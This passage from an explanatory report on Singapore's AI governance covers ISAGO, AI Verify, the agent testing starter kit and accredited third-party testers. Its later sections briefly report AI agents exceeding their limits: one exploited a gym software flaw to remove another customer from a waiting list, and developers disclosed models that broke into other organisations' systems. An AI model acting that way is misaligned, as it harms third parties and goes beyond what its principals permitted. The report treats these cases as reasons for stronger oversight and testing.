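There appears to be no study of whether companies that work through ISAGO treat people better, make fewer mistakes or even fix the gaps they find. The Compendium can't settle this because PDPC selected the cases and published them to inspire other organisations, so a company that completed an assessment and changed nothing was unlikely to appear. The accounts also don't compare the featured companies with similar ones that ignored the Framework.

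There is also little research on similar tools. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, reviewed frameworks collected in November 2022 and considered it unclear how effective they were at assessing and reducing risks. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) examined an AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and judged it valuable because it helps organisations identify specific areas that need improvement. ISAGO could plausibly do the same, but a company that has identified a problem may still decide that fixing it is too expensive.

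Survey results from the consultancy EY (2025) seem more encouraging. According to IT Brief Asia, companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were 34% more likely than others to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings. However, this is a correlation based on executives' accounts of their own companies, and successful companies may simply have more money to spend on governance. EY also sells AI governance services. Revenue is a poor measure of whether ISAGO achieves its purpose, since an insurer could make more money by wrongly refusing people who are likely to claim.

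The survey is even less informative about Singapore. Only 30 of the 975 executives were from there, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Push for responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*. All 30 said their organisations had lost money because of AI-related risks, so their answers can't show which practices prevent such losses altogether.

A better study would follow companies that use ISAGO and similar companies that don't, and compare outcomes such as the share of appeals that succeed. Even checking a year later how many of the gaps a company had closed would be more informative than another set of case studies.

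### The argument over voluntary self-assessment

Without evidence that ISAGO works, the case for it depends largely on its low cost. The guide is free, and a company can start using it without hiring an auditor or waiting for a regulator. A small firm can focus on the few questions that matter for its system, whereas a mandatory audit might discourage it from using AI at all. Small firms would still need help with the questions about data and models.

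Governments can also revise voluntary guidance quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Singapore updated its framework for AI agents twice within six months of launching it. Governments can rarely change legislation that fast. But this flexibility helps only if they use it, and Singapore does not seem to have revised ISAGO.

The main argument against self-assessment is that the people answering the questions may have built the system or be under pressure to launch it. Even honest staff can overlook a problem that an outsider would notice. ISAGO doesn't require companies to provide evidence or publish their answers, so customers can't see the answers or compare companies, and the public can't use the guide to identify careless ones. It may still help a careful company become more careful.

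In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) discuss this problem for Singapore's approach as a whole, which they call "quasi" regulation because the government influences how businesses behave without making formal rules. They see advantages in this approach. Officials can learn from industry before deciding what rules might be necessary, and Singapore, a small country that imports much of its technology, avoids conflict with the different rules of the United States, the European Union and China. But they argue that the absence of strict regulation raises questions about long-term accountability, particularly as generative AI brings new risks, and suggest that Singapore might benefit from stronger accountability measures.

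Allen and his co-authors also point out that Singapore's government can legislate quickly when it thinks it necessary. This makes voluntary guidance more credible there, because companies know rules could follow if they ignore it. A country with a slower or more divided legislature might get much less from copying ISAGO's questions.

Singapore's reliance on self-assessment is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, while only 30 allowed for an independent third party, and some offered both. Independent assessors were usually involved at certification rather than during development. This division is sensible. ISAGO suits a company that wants to find its own weaknesses early, but a customer or regulator who has to rely on the result needs someone else to check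 it.

The peer assessment that Iswaran hoped for in 2020 could have provided such a check. Nanyang Technological University and the Singapore Computer Society now offer a joint certificate in AI ethics and governance, whose holders might carry out these assessments. But there is no published example of a certificate holder or any other outsider assessing a company against ISAGO.

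## How does ISAGO fit with AI Verify and later testing?

ISAGO is mainly for checking how a company governs AI, while AI Verify is for checking a particular AI system. AI Verify combines process checks, in which the company shows that it took a recommended step, with technical tests, in which software measures how the system behaves. The invented insurer could use ISAGO to find out that nobody has authority to suspend its model, and AI Verify to measure how much accuracy the model loses when application forms contain mistakes.

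The two overlap, though. Half of ISAGO's questions concern data and models, and AI Verify has 16 items on accountability, which cover topics such as committees, staff duties and suppliers. A company that used both would answer some questions twice.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey?*, a decision chart from 2024, shows how the foundation expected companies to combine them. The chart sends a company with no internal AI governance framework to the Model Framework and the Compendium of Use Cases. A company that already has one can choose among four tasks:

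- To validate its governance framework, it uses ISAGO for the organisation's practices and AI Verify's process checklist for its practices around the model.
- To test a traditional AI model, it uses AI Verify's software, which covers fairness, explainability and robustness.
- To evaluate an application built on a large language model, it uses Project Moonshot, a separate testing tool.
- To test a supplier's system, it uses either tool to generate a report and then reviews the report.

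On this chart, ISAGO comes after the company has set up some governance, despite the word "Implementation" in its name. The last task helps companies that buy their AI. They may struggle to answer ISAGO's questions about training data, but they can still measure some of what the product does. The chart has no route for AI agents.

### How AI Verify works

IMDA and the PDPC launched AI Verify as a pilot on 25 May 2022. It became open source on 7 June 2023, and an update on 29 May 2025 extended it to generative AI, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The pilot had eight principles and did not apply to generative AI, according to *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024). Seven of the 12 organisations that the foundation names as consulted on AI Verify, including DBS, Google and Microsoft, also appear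 in ISAGO's acknowledgements.

The current checklist, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (2025), has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth and well-being. For each principle, it lists outcomes to achieve, one or more processes for each outcome, and evidence that would show the company carried out each process.

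For example, one outcome under reproducibility is that the model gives consistent output for the same input. The process is to run the model several times and check that the results stay within limits the system's owner accepts. The evidence is a record of that check. The company then marks the item "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

The counters on the foundation's website, one for each principle, add up to 106 checks, while the full document has 112 items. Of these, 94 apply to both generative and traditional AI, 10 only to generative AI and 8 only to traditional AI. That makes 104 items for generative AI and 102 for traditional AI, so neither total matches the website's 106.

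The figure of 106 almost certainly refers to generative AI. The website's counts match the document's counts of generative AI items for seven of the 11 principles. For example, the website has six checks under fairness, and the document has six items for generative AI but ten for traditional AI. The foundation also offers its process-check software only for generative AI. The insurer's underwriting model is traditional AI, so the insurer should work from the document and its 102 relevant items.

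### What the technical tests measure

Five of the 112 items are technical tests. Two are for traditional AI (explainability and fairness), two are for generative AI (safety and fairness), and one is for both (robustness). The other 107 rely on documents, although some of those documents would record tests the company ran itself.

The robustness test for traditional AI compares a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on the same data with noise added. Suppose the insurer's model matches the known answer in 92% of past applications. The insurer then introduces small errors, such as mistyped ages, and the figure falls to 84%. The insurer learns that mistakes on application forms could change the outcome for a noticeable number of applicants. The test for generative AI makes a similar comparison, using prompts with typing errors, synonyms or changed punctuation.

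AI Verify has no fixed pass mark for this or for fairness. The system's owner chooses the fairness measure, and the document lists ten for models that sort cases into categories. The choice can greatly change the result. The insurer's model approves 90% of men and 74% of women. Suppose underwriters review 1,000 applications from each group and judge 920 men and 760 women eligible. If the model approved 880 of those men and 725 of those women, it approved 96% of eligible men and 95% of eligible women. The insurer could accurately report either a 16-point gap across all applicants or almost no gap among eligible ones.

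The second figure also depends on the underwriters being right. AI Verify's fairness test for traditional AI compares predictions with the "ground truth", the correct answer in each case, but the insurer never sees claims from people it refused. If the insurer uses its underwriters' decisions as the correct answers, the test will count any prejudice the underwriters share with the model as accuracy.

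### From questions to evidence

Some of AI Verify's process checks closely follow ISAGO's wording. In question 5.4, ISAGO asks whether the company informed "relevant stakeholders that AI is used in your products and/or services". AI Verify's process 1.1.2 instructs companies to do this, in nearly the same words, and also requires documentary evidence of the communication. The insurer could answer 5.4 from memory, but for 1.1.2 it would need something like a copy of the application form with the notice on it.

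The change adds less for privacy policies. Under 5.4, the World Economic Forum text suggests publishing a policy that could cover third-party involvement, data ownership and portability, data flow, and the standards the company meets. AI Verify's process 1.4.1 repeats this list almost word for word, including the odd suggestion that a public notice should "identify any leakages", and then repeats it again as the evidence. A company therefore proves that it published a policy by producing it, which doesn't show that its data flow as the policy describes.

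Other changes set a higher standard. ISAGO's question 1.2 is only whether the company considered assessing costs and benefits, whereas AI Verify's process 9.11.1 is to carry out an impact assessment that compares AI with alternatives, with the assessment as evidence. ISAGO also labels reproducibility as relevant only in limited scenarios, while AI Verify drops that label and makes it one of the 11 principles, with 12 items.

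AI Verify doesn't replace everything in ISAGO. It has no separate item on letting people opt out of an AI system, and no direct equivalent of ISAGO's question 5.16, on reviewing decisions that have affected people. It mentions reviews in several places, referring to "mechanisms for recourse", redress where feasible and a process for disputed decisions. But the insurer's lack of an appeal process would be easier to overlook with AI Verify than with ISAGO, which is a good reason to follow the foundation's advice and use both.

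AI Verify also relies heavily on the company's own account. The company fills in the checklist itself, decides which items don't apply and explains its answers only where it thinks this is necessary. AI Verify's main advantage over ISAGO is that an outsider who wanted to check the answers would have something to inspect. The foundation lists external auditors among the intended users, but a company can complete the checklist without one.

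### Chatbots and AI agents

ISAGO mentions chatbots in three places. It suggests telling users that they are talking to one (5.4), preventing users from manipulating a chatbot that learns from their responses (5.12), and keeping a record of conversations (5.16). Suppose the insurer adds a chatbot built on a large language model, and the chatbot tells a customer with asthma that a policy covers treatment it excludes. The insurer could have worked through all of ISAGO without testing for such invented answers.

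An AI agent adds further risks because it can take actions. If the insurer let an agent handle claims, the agent might pay the right amount to the right person but open another customer's medical file while processing the claim. Checking only the final payment would not reveal this.

Singapore has since published frameworks for generative AI and for agents, along with a starter kit for testing each. Together with AI Verify, they cover much of what ISAGO lacks:

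| Risk | Closest questions in ISAGO | Later guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | 4.27 and 4.28, on monitoring and realistic testing | AI Verify: tests for hallucination and checks on cited sources |
| Hostile prompts | 4.26, on unexpected inputs | AI Verify: attempts to provoke harmful output, and monitoring of prompts |
| Tool permissions | 4.1, on which data a system may access | Agent framework: human approval for high-stakes actions; agent starter kit: tests of whether the agent keeps to its permissions |
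| Actions along the way | 4.30, on recording how a model reaches decisions | Agent starter kit: analysis of the agent's activity logs |

Work on generative AI began well before the 2025 update to AI Verify. In October 2023, IMDA and the foundation published a draft catalogue of tests for large language models, proposing a baseline of five attributes: robustness, factuality, bias, toxicity and data governance. The draft framework for generative AI followed in January 2024. According to Lai and colleagues, it proposed incident reporting and labels, similar to those on food, that would show users what data and safety measures a developer had used. A starter kit for testing chatbots and other applications built on large language models came out in January 2026.

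The framework for agents, also from January 2026 and since updated, focuses on human accountability. In a parliamentary answer in May, MDDI (2026) said that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should set checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval. It said organisations should also tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which data it can access. To follow this advice, the insurer could let an agent collect documents for a claim but require a person to approve any refusal.

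IMDA announced the starter kit for agents on 14 October 2026. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The kit covers both whether an agent's result was right and how the agent reached it. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave an example of why this matters, as Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. While booking a gym class for a user, an agent in Australia used a flaw in the gym's software to take another customer off the waiting list.

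AI Verify has no items specifically on agents. In August 2026 the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether the government was extending it to cover them. MDDI pointed to the agent framework and mentioned no plan to extend AI Verify. A company that deploys an agent therefore has to combine several documents, and no published chart shows how to do so.

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the 2020 Model Framework, which describes a human-out-of-the-loop system as having "full control". Osmond and Jego argue that this misdescribes how an agent works. The model produces text, and a surrounding program reads the text as an instruction to use a tool, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle. The developer decides which tools the program may run. They argue that describing the system as being in control draws regulators' attention to the model's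 supposed judgement and away from those permissions.

This reading of the Framework is a little harsh, since "full control" there mostly means that nobody can override a decision. Osmond and Jego also judge Singapore's treatment of agents by the 2020 text, though the government had published its agent framework two months before their paper. But they identify a real weakness in ISAGO, because Question 3.2 is about how closely a person supervises decisions, and an agent's permissions can matter more. An unsupervised agent that can only read a public price list may do less damage than a supervised one that can pay claims.

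### From peer assessment to accredited testers

Singapore has built up third-party testing, in which an outside firm tests an AI system, instead of the peer assessment that Iswaran hoped for in 2020. A discussion paper from the AI Verify Foundation recommended independent evaluation in June 2023, and the draft framework for generative AI proposed accrediting testers. The foundation's accreditation programme followed in May 2026.

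On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The programme assesses applicants' testing competence, track record, ability to deliver and financial sustainability, Chee reports. Accreditation lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, so a company still has to check that a firm is qualified to test its system, according to AsiaOne.

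This fills part of the gap left by self-assessment. An accredited firm could try to make the insurer's chatbot invent cover or reveal a customer's medical history. Its staff would have less reason than the chatbot's developers to stop testing once the first results were good. The firm would still depend on clients for its income, which would limit its independence.

Testing a system also differs from assessing the company that runs it. A tester could find that the insurer's model treats similar applicants differently, but might never learn that the hotline staff cannot change a decision. ISAGO covers whether staff can do so. The accreditation programme is for firms that test AI applications, not for people who assess a company's governance. PwC, which gave feedback on ISAGO in 2020, could presumably do both, but its accreditation is for testing.

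### Stronger safeguards and binding rules

Ministers spoke more often about stronger safeguards in the autumn of 2026, after several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 17 September, Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. She wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI", as Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. She cited AI Verify and the Model Frameworks as part of Singapore's work so far. Both are voluntary, unlike aviation safety rules, so Singapore still has far to go before it has a similar system for AI.

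CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) reports that in October, Teo called AI companies' existing safeguards, such as content filters and testing before release, insufficient. Malicious users can avoid these safeguards by switching to openly available models. ISAGO addresses a different problem, since a company's own governance does little to stop a criminal from using someone else's model. Four days after Teo's remarks, CNA reported that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, which could affect the companies ISAGO is for.

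None of this appears to have created a general legal duty. By early November, ministers had not announced any requirement for companies in general to complete ISAGO, use AI Verify or hire an accredited tester. In May, the MP Sylvia Lim had asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI did not specify a trigger, but said it would keep monitoring how sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

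The government has been more willing to legislate against specific harms. In its July answer, MDDI cited a law against misusing digitally generated or manipulated content about election candidates. Finance is also moving faster than other sectors, through the Monetary Authority's guidelines on AI risk.

The government is still deciding what it needs to build for AI agents. On 4 November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where companies could verify an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State at MDDI, supported the aim but said the government would first work with industry and emerging standards before assessing whether a registry was necessary, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). Meanwhile, the Monetary Authority is working with financial institutions and AI firms to develop a system that would check an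 agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keep a record that auditors could examine.
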